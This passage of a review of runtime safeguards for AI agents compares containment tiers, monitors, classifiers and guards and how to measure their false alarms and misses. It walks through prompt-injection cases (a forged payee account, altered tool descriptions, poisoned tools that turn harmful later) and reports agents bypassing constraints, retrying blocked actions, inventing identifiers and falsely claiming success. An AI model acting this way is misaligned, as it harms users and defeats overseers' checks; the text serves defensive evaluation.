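| Tool list added | 6.4% / 77.0% | 5.9% / 63.6% |
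| Behavioural limits added | 6.4% / 79.2% | 1.4% / 57.3% |

Most of the protection comes from blocking. Holding calls did not change attack success on the telecom tasks. On AgentDyn, it stopped most of the remaining attacks but lowered utility by about six points.

A hold relies on the agent's own judgement, which an attacker may already have influenced. Du and colleagues tried an injected message that told the agent to repeat any call it was asked to reconsider. Only 0.6% of these attacks succeeded, but the message fooled even an undefended agent only 9.0% of the time. Automated attacks with up to 200 attempts per task succeeded against RATION in 12.0% and 15.7% of cases. All the successful ones altered tool descriptions, which RATION assumes are trustworthy. When the software restored the original descriptions, the success rate fell to 1.2%.

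RATION also has a risky default. If the model fails twice to produce valid hard rules, the task runs without any. For an agent that can make payments, it would be safer not to start the task.

### MI9's four levels of containment

Wang, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *MI9*, describe a framework developed at the bank Barclays. They warn that abruptly stopping a trading agent could leave the bank with unhedged positions, meaning investments without the offsetting trades that limit their risk. MI9 therefore has four levels of containment, with an emergency stop in reserve:

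1. **Monitoring.** The agent keeps working while the software records more detail and brings in a person for high-risk decisions.
2. **Planning intervention.** The agent can finish its current task but can't make new plans or change its goals until someone has reviewed it.
3. **Tool restriction.** The software withdraws some kinds of tool or replaces them with safer versions, such as read-only access.
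4. **Execution isolation.** The agent continues in a closed environment where tools return realistic but simulated results.

The level of response depends partly on the agent. MI9 scores each agent from 0 to 3 on 12 capabilities, which cover how independently it acts, how much it adapts and how much it remembers between sessions. The total is divided by 36 to give an index from 0 to 1, and cut-offs at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 separate four risk tiers. An agent in a higher tier gets a stronger response to the same violation. The bank can also consider the money at risk and how hard it would be to recover.

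In one example, a trading agent is monitored more closely if it departs unusually from its strategy. Its tools are restricted if it tries to trade an unauthorised product, and it is isolated if a position exceeds 150% of its limit.

Planning intervention helps avoid leaving work half done, but it is dangerous if the current task is the problem. An agent about to pay account 4471 could still do so. Isolation would prevent the payment and let staff examine what the agent does next, but the bill would remain unpaid. The agent's memory would also contain a fake receipt, which someone would have to delete before putting the agent back to work.

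The evidence for MI9 is entirely simulated. Gemini models wrote 1,033 scenarios and the monitoring logs for them, and a separate Gemini run scored the logs. MI9 detected 99.81% of violations but stopped only 57.8% of attempts. Wang and colleagues didn't measure whether the chosen response was proportionate. They report a very low false-positive rate, but they calculated it by dividing false alarms by all detections, so it doesn't show how often MI9 would interrupt harmless work.

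### Pausing, rolling back and escalating

The difficulty of stopping safely is more obvious with robots, because a robot arm may be holding something fragile when the software intervenes. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, April 2026) proposes a control layer between a robot's planning model and its motors. Each skill has a risk level and, where possible, a way to undo it. To undo a grasp, the robot releases the object and pulls back its arm.

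During execution, the session is in one of six states: running, paused, escalated, recovering, completed or failed. A watcher compares sensor readings with the current policy. If it detects a violation, the control layer can pause the robot and keep its state, return it to an earlier safe state, ask a person to decide, or stop. Suppose a robot is fetching an object when someone walks too close. The robot pauses, a person takes over supervision, and the robot resumes once the area is clear. If its grip has become unstable, it first moves to a safer position.

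In 1,000 simulated trials, the watcher detected 61.3% of violations during execution. Unsafe execution continued in 22.2% of cases. Recovery from failures succeeded 90.7% of the time, but rollback succeeded only 53.3%, partly because some skills had no way to undo their effects.

The miss rate mostly reflects the simulation's settings. Qin and colleagues gave the watcher a fixed chance of detecting a violation in each of four environments (30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, averaging 60%). When they set it to 100% everywhere, the watcher detected 96.4% of violations and no unsafe execution continued. But they didn't count the extra false alarms that a more sensitive watcher would cause. The figures for unsafe execution also need care, because the rate was 79.6% in one test with detection set to zero but 100% in another with the watcher removed.

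Qin and colleagues also simulated human approval, using a random signal in place of a person. The software blocked every high-risk action that lacked approval, which shows that the gate works but not that people would make good decisions. If the control layer fails, it halts all actions by default, although they acknowledge that halting can also cause harm when timing is critical.

### OpenAI's monitor for long sessions

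OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a graduated response in real use. The company had given a limited group of staff access to a model built to work alone for long periods. It paused access after finding unwanted behaviour that its earlier tests had missed. Before restoring limited access, it wrote new tests based on the incidents, trained the model to follow instructions better over long sessions and added a monitor.

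The monitor examines the whole sequence of actions as a session runs for signs that the agent is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. If it finds any, it can pause the session and alert the user, who inspects the work and can let the agent continue if the alarm was false. When a session has been running for hours, pausing it wastes much less work than stopping it, because a pause keeps what the agent has done so far.

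OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions than before, and that the actions they missed were all of low severity. It gives no detection or false-alarm rates. Replays also vary, so the model may not have attempted the same action each time.

One of the low-severity misses was a command to kill every process the agent had permission to kill. It timed out before it ran, so it did no damage. Rating such a miss by its outcome understates the risk, since the same command might work next time. L in the interruption rule should therefore be the loss if the action succeeds.

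OpenAI calls the first version deliberately conservative and has since been adjusting it to interrupt less often. By 20 July, several weeks after it began restoring access, the company had observed no serious circumvention of the safeguards. This is encouraging, but OpenAI reported it itself, and it covers only limited internal use.

### How a proportionate response can fail

People who receive too many harmless questions may start approving them out of habit. Partnership on AI warns that badly calibrated monitoring can overwhelm users, though it offers no data. The simulated tests of MI9 and the robot framework can't measure habitual approval, and OpenAI doesn't report how often users resume a paused session. Habitual approval could greatly raise the threshold in the interruption rule. If the user notices a wrong account only one time in 20, a question that costs €1 about the €84.20 bill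 is worthwhile only when the chance of harm exceeds about 24%.

Questions therefore need to be rare and easy to judge. A useful question about the errand would show both account numbers, the sender of each message, and the fact that the user has never paid account 4471. Du and colleagues similarly suggest telling users which rule was triggered and what the monitor measured.

Agents can also respond to a block by trying something else. OpenAI found that earlier models usually stopped when they reached a restriction, but the long-running model often kept trying. RATION's message after a block identifies the rule the agent broke. This helps an honest agent correct a mistake, but it could also help a hijacked one find an alternative to the blocked action. Blocked and held calls don't count towards RATION's limits on calls, but the tokens they use do count towards the token limit.

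The software should keep a separate count of refused attempts and group them by effect, so that calls to `pay` and `bank_transfer` for account 4471 count as attempts at the same action. After the first refusal, it could ask the agent to reconsider. After the second, it could withdraw both payment tools and alert the user.

Temporary exceptions add up too. Suppose RATION's limit is four writes. It holds the fifth, and after each hold it raises the limit by half, to six, nine, 13.5 and so on. An agent that repeats its proposal after every hold can make 100 writes with only eight interruptions, and the gaps between them keep growing. RATION's hard limits don't rise, so payments and outgoing messages should have a hard maximum even if the user didn't mention one. If the operator later calculates new limits from these long runs, future tasks could start with higher limits.

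Finally, an interruption can do harm. If the software stops the electricity errand just after `pay`, the bill is paid but the accountant has no receipt. If the agent's memory doesn't record the payment either, the agent might pay again in the next session. An attacker can exploit these interruptions by sending messages that trigger an alarm whenever the agent tries to pay, until the bill is overdue.

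The developer can reduce this risk by deciding in advance where each task may stop. For the errand, the safest points are before the payment and after the receipt has gone out. If the alarm comes between those points, ordinary code can check the accountant's address and the attachment, then send the receipt without the agent. If it can't, it should at least record the payment and tell the user that the receipt hasn't been sent.

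## Measuring false alarms, lost tasks and delay

A check that blocks a payment to the stranger can also wrongly block a payment to the supplier. Since most bills are genuine, this mistake may well be more common than letting a payment to the stranger through. A published false-positive rate gives little indication of how much harm wrongly blocked payments do until someone converts it into a number of interrupted tasks.

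### From actions to tasks

Suppose a check wrongly flags a share f of harmless actions. If its errors are independent, the chance that a harmless task with n actions meets at least one false alarm is

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

With f = 1%, this is 18% for a task of 20 actions and 39% for one of 50. To keep it to 5% for 50 actions, f would have to be about 0.1%.

In practice, false alarms tend to cluster. An agent that needs the same unusual command ten times may trigger ten false alarms in one task and none in the next. For a false-alarm rate of f per action and n actions per task, the share of interrupted tasks can be as low as f, if the false alarms all fall in the same few tasks, or as high as n × f, if each falls in a different one. With f at 1% and n at 50, the share can be anywhere from 1% to 50%, so a developer has to count interrupted tasks directly.

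### When attacks are rare

Even a good check is usually wrong when it raises an alarm, if attacks are rare enough. Let π be the share of tasks under attack, d the share of attacks that the check detects, and f the share of harmless tasks that it flags. The share of alarms that are correct is

precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

Take one attack in 10,000 tasks, 95% detection and a false-positive rate of 1% per task. In a million tasks, the numbers are:

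| | Attacked | Not attacked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks | 100 | 999,900 |
| Alarms | 95 | 9,999 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms, or about 1%, are correct. Even if the check caught all 100 attacks, that share would stay at about 1%. For half of the alarms to be correct, the check could flag no more than about one harmless task in 10,500.

The problem is hard to see in benchmarks because so many of their test cases are attacks. On AgentDojo's original 629 attacks and 97 harmless tasks, 99.8% of the same check's alarms would be correct.

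An alarm that is usually wrong can still be worth having if responding to it costs little. When an alarm has a 0.94% chance of being correct, the interruption rule justifies asking a question that costs €1 about a €500 payment, but not about the €84.20 electricity bill.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic has published error rates for the two-stage classifier in its coding agent. The first stage gives a one-word answer and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reads the same input and reasons about it before deciding.

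| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data thefts missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage allows about 810 of the 850 harmless actions that the first would have blocked, but it also lets through more than twice as many dangerous actions as the first stage alone. The 17% is nine actions out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as authorising the action. For example, it treated a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the shared history.

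A single false block doesn't stop the agent in this design. The agent receives the reason and looks for another way to do the job. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a person takes over, or the session ends if nobody is there. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, an agent would need about 5,000 harmless actions on average to collect 20 false blocks. Three in a row could come much sooner, because a second attempt often resembles the first. Anthropic doesn't report how many tasks end this way.

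Anthropic adds in its August announcement that about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, included a block. If errors were independent and occurred at the 0.4% rate, false alarms alone would produce that share in sessions of about 26 actions. But the figure also includes correct blocks, so it doesn't measure how much harmless work the classifier interrupts.

The same announcement compares the classifier with people. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89%. The testers rejected about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. These results provide some of the evidence on habitual approval that the simulated tests of graduated responses lacked.

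The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than an owner would be. The comparison also doesn't cover false alarms. Anthropic has since tightened its classifier with help from Apollo Research, an AI safety company, and the miss rate on Apollo's synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic didn't give a new false-positive rate, so users can't tell whether the tighter classifier also blocks more harmless actions.

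### Blocking on any change

Some false alarms come from a rule that is simply too broad. If the supplier's record changes just before a payment, the payment should stop if the supplier has withdrawn the bill, but go ahead if somebody has only added a note. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested how well different guards make this distinction:

- An **epoch guard** blocks the action if anything in the system has changed.
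- A **version guard** blocks it if the record that the agent read has a new version number.
- A **predicate guard** checks the conditions that the action depends on, such as whether the bill is still open, and blocks only if one of them no longer holds.

The experiment used 16 operations, including restarting a job, deleting a file and granting someone access, each with harmful and harmless versions of the same kind of change. It ran scripted actions on a PostgreSQL database and made the change at the worst moment, between the agent's read and its write.

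| Guard | Harmless changes that led to a block | Unsafe writes, all trials | Safe completions, all trials |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 45.5% | 54.5% |
| Epoch | 100% | 0% | 29.0% |
| Version | 80% | 0% | 38.1% |
| Predicate | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |
| Lock the record, then check | 0% | 0% | 89.8% |

The epoch guard stopped every action that was still valid, and the version guard stopped four in five of them. Locking did best because it makes other writers wait until the agent has finished. All of these guards had median delays below a millisecond, so their drawback is lost work rather than delay.

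A guard's false-positive rate depends on the workload as well as the guard. The version guard's rate was 80% because it blocks after any change to the record itself, and four-fifths of the harmless changes in the test were of that kind. The rest affected only other data. In a separate test with 16 programs writing at random times, the version guard's needless blocks rose from 4.8% to 45.5% of attempts as the share of harmless changes rose from 10% to 70%.

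The predicate guard checks only the conditions on its list. Zheng and colleagues tested five hazards that weren't on the list, and it missed all of them. The version guard caught the three that changed the record but missed the two that changed other tables, for example when a new job started to use a file that the agent was about to delete. When the agent's write overlapped with the other program's, adding the missing condition to the list wasn't enough, and both programs also had to lock the same record before checking it.

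If the developer can list the conditions, a predicate guard is clearly better. A version guard is a reasonable fallback, but the software must record the version number when it returns the data. When Zheng and colleagues relied on the version number in the model's proposal, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes, because some models wrote a wrong number that happened to match the new version.

The message an agent gets after a block also affects how much further work the guard causes. Agents retried the now unsafe action in 48.2% of cases when told only that the version had changed, but in 1.6% when told which condition had failed and its current value. The agents were small open models, and larger ones may respond differently.

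### "The Verifier Tax"

Commit guards run in code and add almost no delay. A model that reviews every step costs much more. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, measured the effect on complete tasks, using 50 airline and 115 retail tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated customer under a written company policy. They compared three architectures:

- **Tool-Calling.** One model proposes actions, and they run immediately.
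- **Triad.** The same model acts in turn as planner, actor and verifier. If the verifier rejects an action, the actor receives the reason and tries again.
- **Triad-Safety.** This works like Triad, but the verifier's prompt also contains the policy rules.

After three rejections in one turn, the last proposal runs anyway. This would be a dangerous default in a real system, though it took effect in only 28 runs.

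Sah and colleagues ran every task three times with each architecture on two fairly small models, 2,970 runs in total. A script searched the logs for policy violations, such as changing a booking before checking the customer's identity, acting without the customer's confirmation, or using made-up identifiers. Each cell in the table shows the percentage of tasks completed, followed by the percentage completed without any violation (*safe successes*).

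| Model and tasks | Tool-Calling | Triad | Triad-Safety | Tokens, Triad-Safety relative to Tool-Calling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7 / 0.0 | 25.3 / 0.7 | 23.3 / 0.0 | 2.8× |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2 / 0.0 | 20.0 / 0.0 | 21.5 / 0.6 | 2.6× |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7 / 0.7 | 26.0 / 5.3 | 25.3 / 4.7 | 2.2× |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9 / 2.6 | 5.5 / 4.4 | 5.5 / 2.9 | 2.0× |

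The verifier reduced the number of completed tasks only slightly, but it at least doubled token use and hardly increased the number of safe successes. Some runs used far more tokens than average. On the airline tasks, GLM-4-9B with Triad used an average of 130,000 tokens per run, but one run in 20 used about 355,000 or more.

Most violations involved invented identifiers. In one retail run without a verifier, the customer was reluctant to give identifying details. The agent searched for "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, the tool accepted this, and the agent completed the task. Sah and colleagues suggest having code reject any identifier that didn't come from an earlier tool result, which is close to what CapLite does with recipients and accounts.

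They also report that the verifier intercepted 94.1% of GPT-OSS-20B's forbidden actions in the retail tasks. That is hard to reconcile with the audit, which found invented identifiers in 93.7% of the same model's retail runs. The 94.1% probably covers only the kinds of violation that the verifier could recognise.

Sah and colleagues conclude that agents rarely recover from a block. With Triad-Safety, for example, GPT-OSS-20B completed 20.9% of the airline tasks in which it was blocked. But across both verifier designs, agents succeeded in only 21.3% of runs with no rejection or tool error, and in 18.7% of runs with a rejection but no tool error. So the low recovery rate seems mostly to reflect weak agents. In runs with both a rejection and a tool error, the success rate was just 7.7%. The paper doesn't report how many rejections were mistaken, although it notes that verifiers sometimes confused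 permitted identity lookups with actions that change data.

The study says less about task length than its full title suggests, because it varied the number of turns allowed, not the length of the tasks. These are the percentages of airline tasks completed within a given number of turns:

| Model and architecture | 5 turns | 10 | 15 | 20 | 30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-20B, Tool-Calling | 16.0 | 22.7 | 22.7 | 22.7 | 22.7 |
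| GPT-OSS-20B, Triad-Safety | 9.3 | 20.7 | 22.0 | 23.3 | 23.3 |
| GLM-4-9B, Tool-Calling | 2.7 | 14.7 | 22.0 | 26.7 | 28.7 |
| GLM-4-9B, Triad-Safety | 3.3 | 14.0 | 20.7 | 24.0 | 25.3 |

With GPT-OSS-20B, the verifier slowed the agent down at first, but the agent had caught up by 20 turns. In a separate retail test with limits from 10 to 80 turns, the same model's success rate rose from 3.2% at 15 turns to 5.2% at 30 and then stopped rising. Safe success stayed near zero throughout, so allowing more turns didn't make the agent safer.

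The curves warrant some caution. Another table in the paper gives GLM-4-9B a success rate of 17.3% at 15 turns with Tool-Calling, not 22.0%. The 3.2% is also far below the roughly 20% that GPT-OSS-20B achieved on retail tasks in the main test. Sah and colleagues attribute this to randomness in the simulated customer, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Stronger agents may lose fewer tasks to the checks, or none. In tests of Soteria, which adds a verified plan as well as a monitor, Claude Opus 4.6 completed many more retail tasks with the checks than without them.

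### A false-alarm budget for whole runs

A developer can avoid the compounding problem by setting the limit per run from the start. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) does this for an agent that operates a desktop computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. The alarm is meant to detect runs that will fail. The agent's own reports are little help, because it claimed success in 64 of its 71 failed runs.

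The alarm learns what normal work looks like from successful runs only:

1. Divide the successful runs into two groups.
2. Use the first group to learn the normal range of six signals. These include the number of tokens per step, how unexpected the next screen is, and how often the agent writes phrases such as "not working".
3. At each step t, combine the signals into a score Sₜ, which is high when the step looks unusual. Add the scores up with W₀ = 0 and Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Sₜ − 0.5). A single odd step soon fades, while a series of them builds up. The alarm sounds when Wₜ reaches a threshold θ.
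4. Use the second group to choose θ. Start with a very high threshold and lower it in stages. At each stage, an exact binomial test determines whether the data rule out a false-alarm rate above the budget α. Stop at the first threshold that fails the test and keep the last one that passed.

If future successful runs resemble the calibration runs, there is at least a 95% chance that the chosen threshold stays within the budget. The method doesn't assume that steps are independent, because it counts each run once, however many steps the run has. It also needs no examples of failure, so it doesn't guarantee how many failures the alarm will catch.

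Kumar and colleagues tested it on 361 tasks, of which the agent completed 290:

| Budget α | Successful runs flagged | Failures detected | Median warning before the run ended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 2.4% | 28.2% | 42 steps |
| 10% | 6.6% | 42.3% | 31 steps |
| 20% | 15.9% | 60.6% | 19 steps |

With the 10% false-alarm budget, the alarm detected 42.3% of failures at an actual false-alarm rate of 6.6%, which is below the budget because the binomial test requires a margin. The alarm flagged 30 failures and 19 successes, so 61% of its alarms were correct. That share depends on the failure rate, which was about 20%. If only 1% of runs failed, about 6% of the alarms would be correct.

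Kumar and colleagues also repeated the calibration 200 times and tested each threshold on successful runs that weren't used to set it. The false-alarm rate exceeded the 10% budget in 4.5% of the repeats, which is about what the method is designed to allow. The alarm detected 41% of failures in this test. An alarm that counted only tokens detected 34% at a similar false-alarm rate.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what happens to the run after it is flagged. Stopping runs at the alarm, with a threshold tuned to flag 10% of successes, would cut output tokens by 28.3% but reduce the share of tasks completed from 80.3% to 72.3%. Handing the run to a stronger supervising model does less harm. With the threshold tuned to flag 20% of successes, the alarm flagged 46 successful runs, and 38 of these succeeded again when Kumar and colleagues reran them with the supervisor. Some of the other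 eight might have failed on any second attempt.

The threshold doesn't carry over to a different agent. The false-alarm rate tripled when the agent switched to a stronger planning model. The alarm also missed every failure in media-player and document tasks, where the agent typically finished quickly and was confidently wrong. The tests included no attacker, and Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that an agent trying to avoid the alarm could suppress several of the signals.

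### Why published rates don't compare

The most basic problem in comparing false alarm rates is that some are measured per run and others per action. Zheng and colleagues cite monitors that raised alarms on 29.3% of harmless runs, while Anthropic's classifier blocks 0.4% of harmless actions. If errors are independent, a rate of 0.4% per action would also interrupt 29.3% of harmless runs when each run has about 87 actions. PlanGuard's rates are even harder to compare because their unit is unclear.

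Two tests can also differ in which actions they count. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an outside stress test of auto mode with 253 actions. The test found a miss rate of 81.0% and a false-positive rate of 19.8%, compared with Anthropic's figures of 17% and 0.4%. Only 160 of the 253 actions were of a kind that reaches the classifier, because Claude Code automatically allows some others, such as edits to files inside the project. Among those 160, the miss rate was 70.3% and the false-positive rate was 31.9%. These percentages imply that 51 of the 115 misses never reached the classifier.

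Both ways of counting are legitimate, because the full count measures the protection a user gets and the narrower one measures the classifier's judgement. This account is second-hand and covers scenarios designed to stress the system, so it is weak evidence about ordinary use. Still, it suggests that Anthropic's figures may not hold for other kinds of work.

Results also depend on the model. VIGIL, for example, reduced benign utility far more with Gemini 2.5 Pro than with Qwen3-max. Prompts can change the baseline too, as the instruction to obey injected commands did in PlanGuard's test.

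Finally, many comparisons come from the designers of a competing system, who run someone else's defence in their own setup. CaMeL's designers reported that it could still complete most AgentDojo tasks, but it completed fewer than half of the harmless tasks with either model in the extended version of AgentDojo that Lin and colleagues built to test VIGIL. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) compares its new approval system for coding agents with Claude Code's auto mode, but runs auto mode's classifier on GPT-5.6 Luna instead of an Anthropic model. Such tests are useful for comparing designs under equal conditions, but they don't measure the original product's rates.

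### A measuring procedure

A developer therefore has to measure false alarms, lost tasks and delay on the work the agent will actually do. It is best to start in *shadow mode*, where the check evaluates every action but can't block any, and then do paired runs in which it can block actions.

**1. The check runs in shadow mode on real tasks.** It doesn't block any actions yet, so the existing safeguards stay in place. The system records each action, the check's verdict and how long the check took. People then review all the alarms and a random sample of the actions that passed. This gives the false-positive rate per action and the share of harmless tasks with at least one false alarm.

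Showing that a rate is low takes a lot of data. Under the binomial test that Kumar and colleagues use, a developer needs at least 299 harmless tasks with no false alarms to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of harmless tasks trigger one. For a limit of 10%, 29 such tasks are enough.

Shadow mode can't show what the agent would have done after a block. If the check would have refused the payment in step 3 of the electricity errand, the recorded step 4 still shows what the agent did after making that payment. Later alarms in the same task are therefore less reliable than the first.

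**2. The developer should run the same tasks with and without the check**, using copies of the accounts and files and resetting them between runs. The model, prompts, tools and time limits should stay the same. Some results will differ by chance, so the developer should also run the agent twice without the check. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), which compares versions and settings of Claude Code, has three such control runs. With Claude Opus 5, every setting came within one task of the controls. But a result of 34 out of 45 tasks had a 95% interval from 61.3% to 85.8%, so small differences are easy to miss.

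That paper compares pairs of runs with McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks where the two runs have different outcomes. Suppose that, out of 100 tasks, 12 succeed only without the check and four only with it. The check seems to cause eight more failures overall. If it had no effect, each of these 16 tasks would be equally likely to succeed only with it or only without it, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time. The developer needs more tasks before drawing a conclusion.

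**3. Separate blocked tasks from failed ones.** An unpaid bill may be the check's fault, the agent's fault or the right result. The electricity errand could end in any of these ways:

| What happened | Count it as |
| --- | --- |
| The agent paid the supplier without a block | Completed |
| The check refused account 2210, then accepted it after the agent supplied more evidence | Completed after a false block |
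| The check refused account 2210, and the bill went unpaid | Lost to a false block |
| The agent asked about account 2210 overnight, and nobody answered | Waiting for a person |
| The agent never found the bill | Failed without a block |
| The check stopped a payment to account 4471, and the agent gave up | Harm prevented, task unfinished |
| The agent paid the supplier but forwarded the bank statement | Completed unsafely |

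For the third row, if the agent also fails the same task in the paired run without the check, the false block probably did no harm.

**4. The developer should count the added calls, tokens and seconds,** both from the check itself and from the agent's extra attempts after a block. Time spent waiting for a person should be recorded separately, since one unanswered question can take longer than thousands of fast checks. Reporting the median and 95th percentile along with the average is useful because a few long runs can account for much of the total.

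Dividing total token use by the number of completed tasks is also useful. In the Verifier Tax study, GLM-4-9B used about 58,000 tokens per airline run without a verifier and 129,000 with Triad-Safety. That is roughly 200,000 and 510,000 tokens per completed task. Counting only safely completed tasks reverses the order, to about 8.7 million tokens per task without the verifier and 2.8 million with it. These last two figures are very uncertain because they are based on one safe success without the verifier and seven with it, but they show how much the result depends on which tasks count.

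**5. Repeating the measurement after a change.** A new model, prompt or set of tools can change both the agent's behavior and the check's errors, as the tripled false-alarm rate in CURA's tests shows. The developer can repeat the measurement by putting the check back into shadow mode for the new version, while the old version keeps running with its old threshold.

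## Measuring what the checks miss

A published miss rate covers only the attacks in the test. If a benchmark contains no swapped account numbers, a check can get a perfect score on it and still approve a payment to a stranger's account. Dongol cites work in which attackers who adapted to twelve recent defences got past all of them, so a low attack success rate on a fixed set of attacks is best treated as a lower bound.

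Most of the gaps have one of six causes:

| Cause | Example in the electricity errand | A test that would reveal it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The plan couldn't know a value in advance | The agent pays account 4471 | Change only the account number in the emails, and count the wrong payments that go through |
| The plan allows a harmful call | `pay` handles small bills correctly but diverts a large one | Let a test tool behave well for several calls and then misbehave once |
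| False information changes a decision | An email claims that a direct debit has already paid the bill, so the agent doesn't pay it | Run the task twice with one fact changed and no hostile instructions |
| The final answer is misleading | The agent reports a payment that it never made | Compare every claim in the answer with the trace |
| A side effect bypasses the gate | The answer includes an image whose web address contains the user's bank balance | Record network traffic and account changes separately, and look for any that are missing from the gate's log |
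| Nobody could plan the task in advance | The user asks why last month's payment failed | Use tasks in which each step depends on the previous result, and count the calls that no plan covered |

### Values that only the email contains

Gong and Deng give the clearest example of the first gap when they discuss PlanGuard's limits. If the user's request is "Pay the bill in the email", the isolated planner can confirm that the agent should pay something, but it has nothing to check the account or the amount against. Their formal model also assumes that outside content shouldn't influence the agent's decisions in a harmless task, but the agent can't pay this bill without using the payment details in the email.

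Suppose the agent has read both emails and proposes paying the stranger. A check on tool names, even with a few sensible additions, would go like this:

```
proposed call        pay(account 4471, €84.20)
tool                 pay is in the plan               pass
order                comes after read_email           pass
number of payments   this is the first                pass
amount               matches the supplier's bill      pass
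account              no trusted value to compare      not checked
```

The result would be the same for account 2210. To measure this gap, a tester needs pairs of runs that differ only in the account number. The check should block the wrong number and accept the right one, since a check that blocks both hasn't distinguished them.

Gong and Deng plan to extract such values from the text with fixed rules. In this errand, a rule that looks for account numbers would find both 2210 and 4471, so the developer would still have to decide which message to trust. The main remedies all rely on a source that the stranger can't write to:

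| Remedy | Cost | What can still go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compare the account with a list of approved payees | Someone has to maintain the list, and new suppliers need approval | The list contains an old or wrong number |
| Accept account numbers only from the supplier's verified email address or customer portal | The developer has to set this up for each supplier | An attacker takes over the supplier's mailbox |
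| Ask the bank whether the account holder's name matches the supplier's | Not every bank offers this, and small differences in a name cause false alarms | The attacker opens an account under a similar name |
| Ask the user to confirm the exact account | Attention and delay, especially overnight | The user approves without checking |

The list of payees is probably the best default for regular bills. Suppose a household pays 30 suppliers and each changes its bank account once in ten years. The agent would ask 30 questions at the start and then about three a year. At a company that receives invoices from new suppliers every day, the list would prevent far fewer questions.

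The agent must not be able to edit the list. If it has a tool for saving new payees, the stranger's email could lead it to add account 4471 and then pay it, and the payment would pass the check. Dongol similarly says that a calendar isn't a trusted source if outsiders can send invitations that appear in it.

### Tools that behave well until it matters

A call with the right tool and the right values can still do harm, for example when it is harmless alone but dangerous in combination with other calls. *SciTrace* (2026) describes a system that evaluates whole sequences of tool calls by scientific agents. The system detected 78.8% of the dangerous combinations that a single-step monitor had missed, so about one in five of those got past both.

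Another reason is that the tool itself may be designed to deceive. In *Trust No Tool*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) study what they call *cognitive poisoning*, in which a tool gives plausible results while an agent is trying it out and turns harmful only when a later call meets a hidden condition. In one of their cases, a search tool works normally until the agent exports the latest results with cross-checking switched off. No single message has to look suspicious, so an input filter may miss the attack.

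Their benchmark contains 1,970 episodes, in which harmful cases have harmless counterparts with the same task and the same tool interface. Their defence, VISTA-Guard, decides whether to allow the final call:

1. The agent makes three test calls. It asks for an ordinary response, checks that identifiers and checksums are consistent, and tries the tool in a sandbox.
2. Code counts the warning signs in the results, such as an object whose identifier has changed.
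3. Code also summarises the proposed final call, including any parameters that switch a safeguard on or off.
4. A language model, trained on similar cases, receives both summaries and estimates the risk. VISTA-Guard refuses the call if the estimate exceeds a threshold.

VISTA-Guard scored 84.2 on the kinds of case it was trained for and 56.9 on unfamiliar families of tools. These scores are not accuracies. If A is the percentage of malicious calls that the guard accepts and R is the percentage of harmless calls that it refuses, the score is

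G = max(0, 100 − 2A − 1.5R).

The underlying error rates are more informative:

| Guard and test | Malicious calls accepted | Harmless calls refused | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VISTA-Guard, in-domain | 4.2% | 5.0% | 84.2 |
| VISTA-Guard, unfamiliar tools | 2.4% | 25.5% | 56.9 |
| Simple text classifier, in-domain | 9.1% | 17.7% | 55.2 |
| Simple text classifier, unfamiliar tools | 1.6% | 31.0% | 50.3 |
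| GPT-5.4 as judge, in-domain | 22.2% | 80.4% | 0 |

On unfamiliar tools, VISTA-Guard accepted even fewer malicious calls than before, but its score fell because it refused one harmless call in four. Its lead over a simple classifier also shrank, from 29 points to less than seven. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the unfamiliar cases are simpler than a fully hidden trigger in a working system, so real cases may be harder.

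The 84.2 is also the best result among six underlying models. The other five scored between 39.0 and 67.6, and the best model's score ranged from 60.8 to 100 across five splits of the data.

VISTA-Guard depends on the tool showing some sign of trouble during the test calls. In an example Yan and colleagues discuss in detail, the tool had already returned mismatched checksums twice. If a tool showed no such signs, the guard would have little besides the final call to go on. When Yan and colleagues gave one version of the guard only the final call, it refused 89.0% of harmless calls.

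More test calls can help. In another experiment, GPT-5.4 accepted every call after one or two test calls. After three, it stopped 56.5% of the malicious calls but also refused 29.4% of the harmless ones. But test calls are harder to arrange for `pay`, because each one might move real money. For a payment tool, it makes more sense to compare the receipt with the bank's record afterwards and to limit how much the agent can pay before that comparison.

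### False facts and misleading answers

Gong and Deng limit PlanGuard to attacks that cause unauthorised tool calls, and exclude attacks that make the agent produce misinformation. This is a reasonable scope for a gate, but a false statement can also do harm by preventing a call. If the agent wrongly believes that a direct debit has already paid the electricity bill, it won't propose a payment, so the gate has nothing to check and the bill goes unpaid.

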